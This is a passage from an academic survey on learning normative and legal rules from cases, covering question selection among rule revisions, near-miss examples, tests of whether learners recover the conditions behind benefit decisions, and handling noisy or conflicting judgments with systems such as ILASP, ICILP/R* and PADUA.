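When several repairs fit a use case, Corapi and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. Athakravi's thesis, *Learning and discovering norms in the context of multi-agent systems* (2011), proposes a way to find questions that would help. *Handling Change in Normative Specifications* (Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues, 2012) develops it further.

They look for *relevant literals*, an idea they adapt from Sheila McIlraith's work on generating tests. A relevant literal is consistent with the use case and would rule out at least one proposed revision, but not all of them. This is a weaker requirement than being crucial, because the opposite answer may rule out nothing. The procedure has five steps:

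1. The learner finds several revisions that all satisfy the use case.
2. Each revision becomes a hypothesis, which fails if the conditions of one of its rules hold but the rule's conclusion does not.
3. An ASP solver looks for combinations of facts under which some hypotheses fail and others survive.
4. An algorithm compares the combinations in which a hypothesis fails with those in which it survives. The smallest differences between them are the facts that refute it.
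5. The designer answers a question about the fact with the highest score. The answer becomes part of the use case, and any revision that it refutes drops out.

If a fact would refute n revisions when true and m when false, its score is the smaller of n and m. With ten revisions, a fact that refutes nine if true and none if false scores 0, while one that refutes four if true and five if false scores 4. This favors questions that rule out some revisions whatever the answer, but it ignores how likely each answer is. If refuting a revision takes two facts together, each fact gets half a point.

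Athakravi illustrates the method with beans. A designer wants one particular bean, which is black, special and poisonous, to go in the black bag. The rule could be that black beans go there, or special beans, or poisonous ones. Asking about a white bean that is special but not poisonous helps narrow the choice. If that bean does not belong in the black bag, the rule about special beans is wrong.

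If the bean does belong there, the method rejects nothing, even though only the rule about special beans would have put it there. Step 2 rejects a rule for producing a false conclusion, but not for missing a true one. This makes sense if other rules might supply the missing conclusion. But if each revision is supposed to be complete, a missing conclusion is also evidence against it, and the method discards that evidence.

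### Two tests on the file-sharing rules

The thesis compares the correct repair of the file-sharing institution with a revision that includes a rule under which every VIP commits a misuse at every step. Athakravi's method finds nine facts, any one of which would rule out the bad revision. Seven of them are that Charlie, the VIP, commits no misuse at a particular step, which a designer can confirm without reading either set of rules.

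The first attempt to find these facts produced more than 30,000 answer sets, just to tell two revisions apart. Athakravi reduced this to 1,152 by considering only facts whose rules the revisions change, and only where the conditions shared by the revisions hold. Athakravi also notes that the learner returns few revisions when the problem is well defined. Asking about any relevant fact may then be more practical than searching for the best one.

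The 2012 paper compares four revisions of the rule about what counts as a download. The last two columns of the table give each revision's prediction for step 6, when Alice takes block x4 from Bob without having shared since her last download. These predictions follow from the printed rules.

| Revision | What counts as a download | Violation by Bob? | Violation by Alice involving x1? |
|---|---|---|---|
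| 1 | Taking a block from someone who has it | no | no |
| 2 | As in 1; also, after any violation, everyone counts as downloading all the offender's blocks | yes | yes |
| 3 | Taking a block from oneself | no | no |
| 4 | As in 1; also, an offender counts as downloading every block that anyone has | no | yes |

Five questions have the highest score, 0.5. There is one for each block, and each is about whether Bob commits a violation at step 6. Athakravi and colleagues report that a "no" to any of them would rule out revisions 2 and 4. A "yes" would rule out one of the two, provided that Bob had committed no misuse.

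Under the printed rules, however, a "no" should rule out only revision 2. Revision 4 adds downloads only for the offender, Alice, so it also predicts no violation by Bob. The thesis had warned that treating violations as free assumptions could mislead in this way, because no revision changes the rules that define violations.

The question about Alice and x1 is better because it splits the revisions two against two. But it scores 0, since the method doesn't count a "yes" against revisions 1 and 3, which have no way of producing that violation. This one-sidedness may also explain why Athakravi and colleagues found no fact that could dismiss either of them. They suggest making the trace longer, but it might be enough to ask whether Alice's first download counts as a download. Under revision 3 it doesn't, because she took the block from Bob. (As printed, revision 3 cannot even produce the violation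 that the use case requires, so part of it is probably missing.)

These tests show that a program can find useful questions in a learner's output. But one test involves only two revisions and the other only four, and neither measures how much of the designer's time the questions would save. The method also can't supply the use case that produces the revisions. Athakravi had hoped to generate use cases this way, but concluded that the designer would already have to know how the rules should change.

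### Changing one feature at a time

A person can look for informative cases without rival rules to compare. One way is to change a single feature of a settled case. If the verdict changes, the two cases form a *near-miss pair*, and the feature must matter. Suppose the library's actual rule is to fine late borrowers who got a reminder. The settled case could be the late loan to an adult who was sent a reminder, for which the librarian imposes a fine.

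| Change to the loan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Returned on time | no fine |
| No reminder | no fine |
| Borrower is a child | fine |

These three verdicts also settle the other loans. In the fines example, where rules cannot contain negated conditions, any hypothesis that gives a different verdict on even one of the eight kinds of loan gets one of the three wrong. With 20 features, the original case and 20 changes would be enough to identify a single rule, although the features have more than a million combinations.

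The method can fail when a norm has alternative grounds. Suppose the library fines late borrowers who got a reminder by letter or email, and the borrower in the starting case got both. Removing either reminder alone makes no difference, so each looks irrelevant. The librarian would have to remove both to see that reminders matter.

GenEth's negative cases reverse every differential at once, so they are not usually near misses, but the clear-lane case is an exception. Its negative version shows that taking control is wrong at (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), where the only difference is the driver's loss of autonomy. Three of the cases in which the car should take control differ from this in a single duty:

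- the weaving driver, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0);
- the driver far above the speed limit, (0, 0, −2, 4, 0);
- the driver who fails to brake for a person, (0, 0, −2, 0, 2).

These contrasts explain much of the learned principle, because GenEth learns from them that a gain in any one of lane-keeping, respect for the speed limit or harm prevention can justify overriding the driver.

### Generating every combination

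In a small domain, an ethicist can judge every case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen trained MedEthEx on four of its 18 possible combinations, but an ethicist could have judged all 18 in an afternoon.

The driving domain is much larger. With the scales that the six cases require, there are 18,225 possible lists of differentials. Swapping the actions halves the work, leaving 9,112 comparisons. Many of these describe situations that could not happen on a road, and someone would have to turn each of the others into a situation that an ethicist could judge.

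A more realistic goal is to show the learner at least one conflict between each pair of duties. Five duties make ten pairs, so this takes at most ten cases, and possibly fewer because one case can involve several conflicts. The six driving cases cover only half of the pairs.

| Duty | Duties it conflicts with in the six cases |
|---|---|
| Driver's autonomy | all four others |
| Preventing harm | autonomy, speed limit |
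| Speed limit | autonomy, preventing harm |
| Preventing collisions | autonomy |
| Staying in lane | autonomy |

GenEth's help system can suggest what type of case might refine the principle. Anderson and Anderson mention this feature in one sentence, without explaining how the system chooses a suggestion or testing whether the suggestions help. A simple way to generate suggestions would be to list the pairs of duties that have not conflicted in any case so far.

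### Who picks the cases?

The table has gaps because the Andersons asked when a car should take control from its driver. In every driving case, the car either takes control or leaves the driver in control, and taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy. GenEth therefore learns a lot from these cases about when to override a driver, but very little about how to steer. If the Andersons had asked which way the car should swerve, they would have collected different conflicts and probably learned a different principle, even with equally sound verdicts.

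The learned principle ranks staying in lane equally with saving a pedestrian's life because staying in lane never conflicts with preventing harm in these cases, not because anyone compared the two duties and judged them equal.

Anderson and Anderson also use only verdicts on which ethicists agree. This should keep out some mistakes, but it probably also removes many conflicts between serious duties, since ethicists are likely to disagree most about those. Easy cases can still be informative, though. Few ethicists would hesitate to say that the car should leave its lane to save the pedestrian, and their answer would still have changed the principle. The best cases to look for are those where the hypotheses give different verdicts and ethicists agree on the right one.

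### Exceptions found in use

Once an institution is running, it will produce cases its designers never imagined. In the system De Vos presents, the participating agents supply these cases by asking for a change when a rule causes them trouble.

Complaints are a biased sample. A borrower who gets an unfair fine will complain, but one who wrongly escapes a fine will probably keep quiet. If a library trains its learner only on successful complaints, every example will be a fine that should not have been charged, and the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples will be that no one should ever be fined.

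The library could correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of loans that nobody complained about. It would need a random sample anyway to measure how well the rule works. Hand-picked cases are good for teaching a rule, but a rule's accuracy on them does not show how often it will be right about ordinary loans.

### Using a language model to find cases

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) includes prompts that make a language model check whether a test is worth doing. The model receives several rival accounts and a proposed test, and lists the accounts that the test would tell apart. If there are none, it has to name a better test. After the test, another prompt has the model identify which accounts the result has refuted, and specifies that a result does not refute an account that predicted nothing about the test.

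These prompts are not specific to norms, and the warning would need to change for a learner that uses negation as failure. In that case, if a complete set of library rules does not produce a fine for Dana, the rules imply that Dana pays nothing, so a fine for Dana would refute them.

When the rival rules are logic programs, a solver can find exactly where they disagree, so a language model may be more useful for turning the chosen combination of features into a believable story. A person would have to check that the story adds nothing relevant. If it mentions that Dana was late because of a funeral, the librarian may waive the fine for that reason. The learner would see only the verdict and might conclude that the fine was waived because of the missing reminder.

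## Do rule learners recover the reasons behind decisions?

A learner can match every verdict and still miss the reason, as with the fine waived because of a funeral. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a learner's verdict matches the real one. A *rationale* is what would justify the verdict. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) gives the applied rule as an example of a rationale.

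Measuring a learner's accuracy requires only a list of verdicts, but checking whether it has found the rationale behind them is harder because the checker must already know that rationale. The clearest experiments therefore use invented decisions, whose rationale is known.

### A benefit with six known conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

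1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men);
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 applicants, half of whom qualified. Each had 64 features, but only 12 mattered to the six conditions.

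Bench-Capon trained three neural networks of different sizes on these decisions and tested them on 2,000 new applicants. The networks decided between 98.75% and 99.25% of these cases correctly. Bench-Capon then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied only their age and sex. Two of the networks approved applicants of almost any age, including five-year-olds, for a benefit meant for pensioners. The third set the age limit far too low, with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition.

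### How a learner can miss two conditions and still score 99%

The program made a sixth of the refused applicants fail on age, a sixth fail on contributions, and so on. It filled in their other features at random, so most failed several conditions.

Suppose there are six conditions and 96 refused applicants, 16 designed to fail each condition, and each applicant has an even chance of failing any of the other conditions too. A learner that knows only four of the conditions will refuse the 64 applicants designed to fail those four. Of the other 32, on average half also fail the first condition it knows, half of the remaining 16 fail the second, and so on, leaving only two that it wrongly accepts. If there are also 96 qualified applicants and it accepts them all, it gets 190 of 192 verdicts right, or 99%. In Bench-Capon's calculation, knowing one condition catches 58% of the refusals, two 83%,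 three 94% and four 98%.

The even chance is an assumption, and some conditions are much harder to meet. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues later used to generate such data, a random applicant has a 19% chance of having an adequate contribution record and a 30% chance of having capital low enough to qualify. A learner that learned every condition except the one about contributions would misclassify only about three of 2,400 cases.

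Bench-Capon next generated refused applicants who each failed exactly one condition. In a test with these near misses, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. If half the applicants in this test qualified, a network that had fully learned four conditions would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably learned those four imperfectly as well.

Training on near misses raised two of the networks' scores on the harder test to about 98%. The learned age limit was still 15 years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men, but the gap between the sexes was right. The smallest network scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after this training, so that test could not distinguish a network that ignored age from one that took it into account.

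Real refusals may be more like the second kind of data. Bench-Capon suggests that people rarely apply for a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it, so most refused applicants should fail only one or two conditions. But this assumes that applicants roughly understand the conditions.

### The same applicants, with rule learners

People can at least see the rules that a rule learner produces. *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) presents HeRO, which produces defeasible rules ranked by strength, so that a stronger rule overrides a weaker one. HeRO starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the rule, at whatever rank, that most increases the number of correct verdicts.

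On the benefit data, HeRO learned to grant the benefit by default, with five exceptions: the applicant is not the spouse, is absent, is under 60, has too much capital or lives at the wrong distance. These rules were 99.8% accurate, although they include no condition on contributions. They were 82% accurate on refusals with a single cause.

(The printed distance rule refuses people who live near an in-patient, which is the wrong way round. A theory that really did this would refuse half of the qualified applicants, so someone probably swapped a label.)

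*Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) tested CN2, a standard rule learner, with and without reasons from an expert. Without reasons, CN2 found six rules that were 99% accurate on new applicants. Five were correct or nearly so, but the sixth was to refuse everyone over 89, which no condition requires.

| Condition | Neural networks | HeRO | CN2 | CN2 with an expert's reasons |
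|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensionable age | missed or badly wrong | 60 for everyone | 60 for everyone | 60 for everyone |
| Contributions | recognized as relevant | missed | one of ten pairs of years | partly |
| Spouse | found | found | found | found |
| Not absent | found | found | found | found |
| Capital | found | found | found, limit slightly low | found, limit slightly low |
| Distance | missed | one half of it | missed | both halves, limit slightly low |
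| Accuracy | 98.75–99.25% | 99.8% | 99% | 99.8% |

Johnston and Governatori used their knowledge of the benefit to divide age and capital into ranges beforehand, which made the limits easier for HeRO to learn.

Neither rule learner learned that men must be 65. Možina and colleagues explain that every man between 60 and 65 who was refused in their data also failed another condition. The age limit of 65 therefore made no difference to any verdict.

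Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *Learning Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, later reached 99.6% on 2,000 such applicants with decision trees of only 11 nodes. A binary tree with 11 nodes contains five yes-or-no questions, so it can use at most five of the 12 relevant features. They say that a thorough evaluation of rationales was outside their scope, and the 99.6% score alone does not show that the trees learned the law.

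### Making the learner use an expert's reasons

Možina and colleagues call their method *argument-based machine learning*. In their introductory example, three customers apply for credit. The bank approves Mrs. Brown and Miss White, who are both blond, and turns down Mr. Grey, who is not. The rule "approve blond customers" fits all three decisions. If the expert adds that Mrs. Brown got credit because she is rich, the learner needs a rule for her case that includes wealth as a condition.

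On the benefit data, the method works like this:

1. Learn rules from the training cases in the usual way.
2. Find the most troublesome case. The program splits the training cases at random ten times, learns from 70% and tests on the rest, and picks the case it most often gets wrong.
3. Ask an expert for the reasons behind the verdict in that case.
4. Learn again. At least one rule that covers the case must now include all of the expert's reasons among its conditions.
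5. Repeat until the internal tests produce no more errors.

The expert had to explain only seven of the 1,680 training cases. After the expert explained that one applicant lived too far from an in-patient, the learner replaced its rule about people over 89 with a correct rule about distance. The final set of 11 rules misclassified one of 720 test applicants. Many offices already record brief reasons for their decisions, and this method identifies which of those reasons are worth reading.

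The contributions condition was still far from right. An applicant who has missed any two of the five years should be refused. There are ten possible pairs of years, but the final rules refuse an applicant who has missed exactly two years for only two of those pairs. The applicant they misclassified had missed one of the other eight pairs.

The expert's reasons were part of the problem, because giving more reasons than necessary makes the rule too narrow. In the first case, the expert correctly said that the applicant had missed years 1, 4 and 5, but any two of them would have been enough. The rule had to include every reason, so the learner could not shorten it, and someone who had missed only years 1 and 4 could be accepted.

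The method could not correct the age limit for men either. Its questions cover only cases that the rules get wrong, and the data contained no case in which the wrong limit led to a wrong verdict.

### Tests for one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's check on age into a general method that works with any kind of learner. The first step is to check that the learner is accurate enough to be worth examining. The second is to build a test set for each condition of interest, in which all the other conditions are met and only that one decides the outcome. The last is to compare the learner's decisions with the correct ones.

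They repeated the 1993 experiment with modern software and more data. The table gives the average accuracy of their smallest network over 50 runs.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Refusals with one cause | Age and sex alone | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary applicants | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary applicants | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, with one cause for each refusal | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

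Guessing would score 50% on the distance test, and refusing everyone would score 57.5% on the test of age and sex. The network learned essentially nothing about either condition from 2,400 ordinary applicants. Training on twenty times as much data helped a little, but changing the kind of refusals in the training data helped far more. Scores on the ordinary test barely reflected these differences.

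Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the benefit with only the age and distance conditions. Networks trained on ordinary refusals learned both, and the larger networks reached at least 98% accuracy on each condition's own test. Neither condition was therefore too difficult to learn. In the full version, networks could predict the verdict almost as well from the other four conditions alone.

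Their second domain was a real one, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage. The person's act must have caused the damage, and it must be unlawful and imputable to that person, for example because it was their fault. If the act broke a statute, the statute must also have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them.

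The largest network, trained on 500 cases, was 98.2% accurate on similar cases and 96.8% accurate on all 1,024. On the 128 cases where only imputability was in question, it was 91.5% accurate, compared with 87.5% for a network that always imposed the duty to pay for damage. Steging and colleagues report that the network wrongly imposed the duty in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable, but the 91.5% accuracy implies about 68%. On either figure, it usually imposed the duty when the law did not attribute the damage to the person.

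The makeup of the training data helps explain this. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Half of the 500 training cases had no duty, so only about four of them could have taught the network that imputability matters by itself.

### What carries over to inductive logic programming

None of these learners is an ILP system in the full sense. Neural networks don't produce rules, and CN2 and decision trees test only the values of a fixed list of features. HeRO uses a top-down search taken from ILP, but its rules have no variables. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) mentions argument-based learning as an example of ILP, but the version that Možina and colleagues tested cannot express relations between objects.

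That ability would help with contributions. Propositional rules need a separate rule for each of the ten pairs of years, while an ILP system with suitable background knowledge could use one:

```
refused(P) :- missed(P,Y1), missed(P,Y2), Y1 != Y2.
```

But the data would cause the same problem for ILP. If only three of 2,400 applicants fail on contributions alone, leaving out this rule causes three errors, while including it adds four literals. A learner that minimizes errors plus length, one of the preferences compared earlier, would therefore leave it out. A learner that has to fit every case would need some rule for those three applicants, but a smaller sample might not include any such applicants.

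Argument-based learning and the tests for single conditions should both transfer easily to learning normative rules. An ILP system could reject any hypothesis that explains a case without the expert's reasons, and a designer could write a small test set for each condition in a code of conduct. The ethical systems described earlier did neither. The Ethical Turing Test, for example, collected ethicists' answers but not their reasons, so it could not show whether they agreed with GenEth for the same reasons.

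### Learning from real judgments

Dovier and colleagues do use an ILP system, ILASP, on real judgments. For most groups of articles, they encoded about 22 judgments, and for the largest group 70. From one judgment, ILASP learned that someone who slaps another person has caused damage:

```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

For several groups, Dovier and colleagues wrote the candidate rules themselves, some directly from earlier judgments, and ILASP chose among them. This provides little evidence that ILASP can find a rationale, because the rationale was already among the candidates. The researchers report how long learning took, but not how well the rules decide new cases or whether each condition works in isolation.

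The program can also explain its verdicts, for example by tracing a conviction for injury to the facts that Carlo intended to harm Beatrice and caused a skin lesion. This shows how the encoded rules lead to the verdict, but a judge could have reached the same verdict through different reasoning.

Language models can work directly from the text of judgments. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave them sets of five to ten Chinese judgments that cited the same articles, removed the citations, and asked for the rules the cases shared. The test contained 216 sets. Law graduates had listed the *explicit* rules, which come from the statutes, and the *implicit* rules, which appear only in how courts decide.

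Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 75% of the explicit rules and 43% of the implicit ones. DeepSeek-V3 did better, recovering 85% and 65%, when it alternated between proposing rules and checking them against the cases, but only 57% of its proposed rules were correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' existing knowledge of Chinese law probably helped with the explicit rules, so the implicit rules are the better test of induction.

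The task also leaves out much of what makes legal rules difficult. A rule counts only if it applies to more than half the cases in its set, and Fan and colleagues exclude defeasible rules. An exception that decides one case in ten would not appear in the answers.

### Is there a single rationale to find?

The invented benefit has exactly one correct set of conditions, because Bench-Capon wrote them. The principle behind a real decision is less clear-cut. Lawyers call this principle the *ratio decidendi*, and Governatori and Stranieri describe identifying it as one of the main and most controversial issues in law.

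In a pilot by Fan and colleagues, three annotators independently listed the rules behind the same 20 sets of cases. The researchers compared each pair of annotators by dividing the number of rules in both lists by the number in either. Agreement was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules but only 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit ones. At that level, two annotators who each listed ten implicit rules would have about seven in common. A model that recovers 65% of one annotator's list may therefore be doing nearly as well as another annotator would.

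Research on the European Court of Human Rights has found similar disagreements. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), experts separately marked the facts they thought made a violation more or less likely, so that researchers could study where the experts differed. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), one expert marked the facts that supported a violation in ten cases. A second expert then judged whether those facts, and the facts that two automatic methods had selected, supported the outcome and were sufficient for it. As the title indicates, experts disagreed with the automatic methods. The first expert knew the outcome but had not seen the Court's reasoning, so the human benchmark was one lawyer's justification, which may differ from the Court's.

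A factor can also influence a decision without justifying it. Fan and colleagues give an example of an implicit rule: Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences. A learner optimised only for accuracy should use the defendant's sex if it improves predictions, but a court could hardly offer it as a reason. Možina and colleagues consider such findings useful because comparing the rule officials follow with the one they are supposed to follow can expose bias. But applying the learned rule to new defendants would continue the bias.

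Even under a perfectly clear law, a decision may have no single reason. An applicant who is too young, too rich and not married to the patient fails three conditions, any one of which justifies the refusal. No single condition is the real reason, so it is reasonable to test instead whether a learner would still refuse an applicant who failed only one of them. An office could make its rules easier to learn by recording every condition an applicant fails, not just the first one an official notices.

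## What happens when judgments are wrong or contradict one another?

An official who records every reason for a refusal can still tick the wrong box, and a colleague may decide the same kind of case differently. Suppose the librarian fines Finn but not Gia, although the records show the same facts about both: the book was late, the library sent a reminder and the borrower is an adult.

A rule that doesn't name people can use only the recorded facts, which are the same for Finn and Gia. Any set of such rules that fines Finn therefore fines Gia too, so no hypothesis made of them is both complete and consistent, however long it is. A learner could fit both verdicts by naming Gia as an exception. If only one answer set has to agree with the verdicts, it could also use a choice rule under which any late borrower may or may not be fined, but that rule doesn't determine whether the next late borrower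 is fined.

### Four explanations

| Why the verdicts differ | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The librarian meant to fine Gia and clicked the wrong button. | Correct the record or disregard it. |
| A missing feature | Gia came on the due date and found the library shut, but the records don't include closures. | Record closures. |
| An exception | The records show that Gia was in hospital, but the current rule ignores this. | Add a condition to the rule. |
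| A disagreement | Another librarian handled Gia's loan and thinks a first offence deserves only a warning, whereas the first librarian disagrees. | Decide whose view applies, or keep both. |

An exception is the easiest of these for a learner to handle, because the recorded facts differ and a longer rule can use the difference. The other three can leave identical records, in which case no algorithm can tell them apart from the data alone and someone has to ask the librarians. If a librarian reverses her verdict on a second look, the first verdict was a slip. If she points to a difference between the loans, the vocabulary needs a new feature, which is how GenEth treats every contradiction. If two librarians agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts, they disagree about the norm.

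Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, encountered similar problems in surveys of people's preferences. Some people who compared cars two at a time contradicted themselves, for example by preferring car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. In a survey about sushi, everyone gave a consistent ranking, but the rules might still be unable to reproduce a person's ranking if the data left out something that person cared about. Law and colleagues treated both problems as noise, which is reasonable for sushi but in ethics could hide a consideration that ought to count.

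### Paying a penalty for each misfit

When only some labels are wrong, a learner can often fit every label by making its program longer. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) warns that this leads to large programs with extra rules that exist only to cover mislabelled examples.

ILASP, the ASP learner that Dovier and colleagues used on Italian judgments, can instead leave an example uncovered and pay a penalty. Law and colleagues define the score of a hypothesis H as

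score(H) = length(H) + the sum of the penalties of the examples that H leaves uncovered.

The length is usually the number of literals in the hypothesis. ILASP looks for the hypothesis with the lowest score, which must cover every example with an infinite penalty. If every penalty is 1, the score equals the simple description-length score in the fines example.

Suppose the library has 20 late returns and only a late return can lead to a fine. The librarian fined 19 of the borrowers and excused one, a child who got no reminder. The fined borrowers include six adults who got no reminder and six children who did. As before, the rules can't contain negated conditions.

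| Hypothesis | Length | Errors | Score if each penalty is 1 | Score if each penalty is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine nobody | 0 | 19 | 19 | 95 |
| Fine every late return | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Fine late adults, and fine late borrowers who got a reminder | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With a penalty of 1, the learner treats the child's case as an error, and the rule it learns would fine the next child in the same position. With a penalty above 4, the learner adopts the longer hypothesis. The verdicts are the same in both columns, so the designer's choice of penalty determines whether the library excuses such children.

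A designer who knows how reliable each label is can vary the penalties. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses ILASP to learn the structure of a robot's task from unreliable sensors. In the paper's example, a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports that the robot has reached a coffee machine. Only two of the 108 squares on the map have coffee machines, so the report has a 65% chance of being true. Likewise, if a library reviewer is right 99% of the time and 2 in 108 loans break a rule, about a third of the breaches the reviewer reports will be false alarms.

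### How much error can these learners tolerate?

Law and colleagues tested ILASP by deliberately mislabelling examples. One task was to learn when a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. With up to 200 examples, 20% of them mislabelled, ILASP's average accuracy on new networks rose well above 90%. Another task was to learn a traveller's preferences from pairs of journeys. ILASP's accuracy was above 90% when 20% of the comparisons were wrong, and just under 80% when 40% were wrong.

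Law and colleagues also tested ILASP on tasks where most of the labels were wrong. On the "less than" task, it learned "greater than or equal to". They argue that a learner should do this, since the opposite rule fits most of the examples. For norms, this means that a penalty score does not protect against a mistake that most of the judges share.

ILASP starts by listing every rule that the language bias allows, whereas MaxSynth, the system in Hocquette and colleagues' paper on description length, generates small programs one at a time. It keeps those that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negative ones, and uses a solver to find the combination with the lowest cost. It discards any program that it can prove is too long to belong to the best combination. MaxSynth can handle noise levels of up to about 30%. Sharma and colleagues compared their message-length measure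 with MaxSynth's cost function on 30 datasets, after randomly reassigning the labels of 10% to 50% of the training examples. They found no significant difference in accuracy.

Law et al. and Sharma et al. both corrupted randomly chosen labels. Random errors tend to cancel out because they don't all support the same wrong rule. But if an office repeats the same misunderstanding across its decisions, each additional decision adds to the evidence for the wrong rule.

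### Conflicting advice for a chatbot

Learning case by case makes conflicts harder to resolve, because a new example may contradict a rule the system has already learned. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) addresses this problem for a chatbot that talks to teenagers about mental health. It builds on ILED, which Dyoub and colleagues used for customer service but which fails when labels conflict.

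In their test, a teenager writes, "I am so sad, I want to die". People tell the chatbot how to respond, and their suggestions conflict. Some say that it should restrain the teenager, but there is also malicious advice to encourage suicide. The new system, ICILP/R*, works as follows:

1. For each example, build the most specific rule, with all the available facts as conditions.
2. Treat two rules as conflicting if they have the same conditions but different conclusions.
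3. Score each rule by subtracting the number of examples that contradict it from the number that support it.
4. Keep the rule with the higher score and discard the other.

If two people recommend restraint and one recommends encouragement, the scores are 1 and −1. The system looks for conflicts at three points: between new examples and existing rules, among the new examples themselves, and between new rules and stored examples. In the test it kept this rule:

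```
decision(restraint,X) :- want_to_die(X), input(X).
```

Wang and colleagues consider the rule ethical because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm. But the system doesn't use the First Law to learn. It counts users' suggestions, so if malicious users outnumbered the others, it would learn to encourage suicide. A designer should prevent this with a fixed constraint in the background knowledge.

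The test for conflicts is also crude. Taken literally, it would treat "restrain the teenager" and "give the number of a helpline" as conflicting, although a good response would include both. It would also miss a conflict between two rules if one had an extra, irrelevant condition.

The ethical test uses only one sentence, so the system's accuracy has to be judged on other tasks. Wang and colleagues added contradictory labels to 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, the video dataset described earlier. ICILP/R* did much better than two simple ways of making ILED tolerate conflicts. But its F1 score on test data was 0.93 when 0.1% of the labels were changed and fell to 0.66 when 1%, or about ten examples, were changed.

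Wang and colleagues also compared ICILP/R* with other ASP-based learners. At recognizing when people in the videos meet, it scored 0.85, behind FastLAS but ahead of ILASP (0.84) and OLED (0.79). Its lead of 0.01 over ILASP means little, because Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers and dropped some of their own test sets whose labels looked wrong. At dividing sentences into phrases, ICILP/R* averaged 0.748 across five tasks, against 0.733 for INSPIRE. They left ILASP out of this comparison, but Law and colleagues had already reported ILASP scores that average 0.756 on the same tasks. ICILP/R* therefore seems to be about as accurate as ILASP, and it has the advantage that nobody has to set penalties in advance.

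### Two offices with different misunderstandings

Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, in *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment*, deal with systematic errors. They cite research suggesting that officials in the Netherlands typically got more than 20% of welfare decisions wrong. In the United States, the share of disability claims that succeeded in 2000 ranged from 31% in Texas to 65% in New Hampshire. They argue that offices misunderstand complex rules in different ways, so one office can help correct another.

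The PADUA system has two software agents, each with its own database of past decisions, argue about one new case at a time. An agent searches its database for features that usually go with a particular verdict and proposes them as a reason for that verdict. The other agent can respond by adding a feature of the case that makes the verdict less likely, proposing a reason for the opposite verdict, or showing that the proposed reason also implies something false about the case. The first agent can then refine its reason. PADUA is not an ILP system and never settles on a general set of rules.

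The experiment used an invented housing benefit for pensioners. Each of two offices had made 1,000 correct decisions and 500 wrong ones. The first office paid men from the age of 60, although men had to be 65. The second should have exempted only members of the armed forces from the residence condition, but it also paid merchant sailors and diplomats living abroad. Judging by the first office's database, a 62-year-old man who applies would seem to qualify, but the second office's database includes correct refusals of men his age.

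A third of the original decisions were wrong, but PADUA decided 95.8% of cases correctly when the first office's agent argued for payment, and 92.7% when the second office's agent did. Two decision-tree methods trained on the combined databases scored 95.9% and 91.5%, so having the agents argue was no more accurate than pooling the data. Running each case twice, with the agents swapping roles, gave a more useful result. In a further test with 1,500 cases, both runs were wrong in only five, or about 0.3%. (Wardeh and colleagues give 0.003%, which must be a mistake.) The runs disagreed in 288 cases, about 19%.

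An office could therefore accept the verdicts on which both runs agree and send the rest to an expert. If the expert always decided correctly, only the five shared errors would remain. The expert would have to check almost twice as many cases as the 10% that Wardeh and colleagues describe as current practice, but officials chose that 10% at random. Combining PADUA with one of the decision trees would reduce the checking to 13.5% of cases and leave about 0.5% wrong. These results depend on the offices making different mistakes. If both had paid men from 60, their agents would not have disagreed about it, and the comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

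### Keeping the disagreement

Every case involving PADUA's benefit has a correct answer, but when people disagree about what a norm should be, there may be no error to remove.

One option is to learn separate rules for each person or group. Law and colleagues did this with the car survey, in which 60 people each compared ten cars. ILASP learned each person's preferences as *weak constraints*, which rank answer sets instead of ruling them out. One person cared most about having a hybrid, then about automatic sedans, then about a small engine. The rules correctly predicted 86% of comparisons when all those involving one car were withheld from learning and used as the test. Wang and colleagues suggest separate rule bases for regions with different ethical standards, since rules learned from everyone tend to reflect what most people think.

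Separate rules for different groups suit matters that people can reasonably settle for themselves or locally. They work poorly in a library, where Gia's fine shouldn't depend on who is at the desk. They also leave fewer examples for learning each group's rules, and someone has to decide what the groups are.

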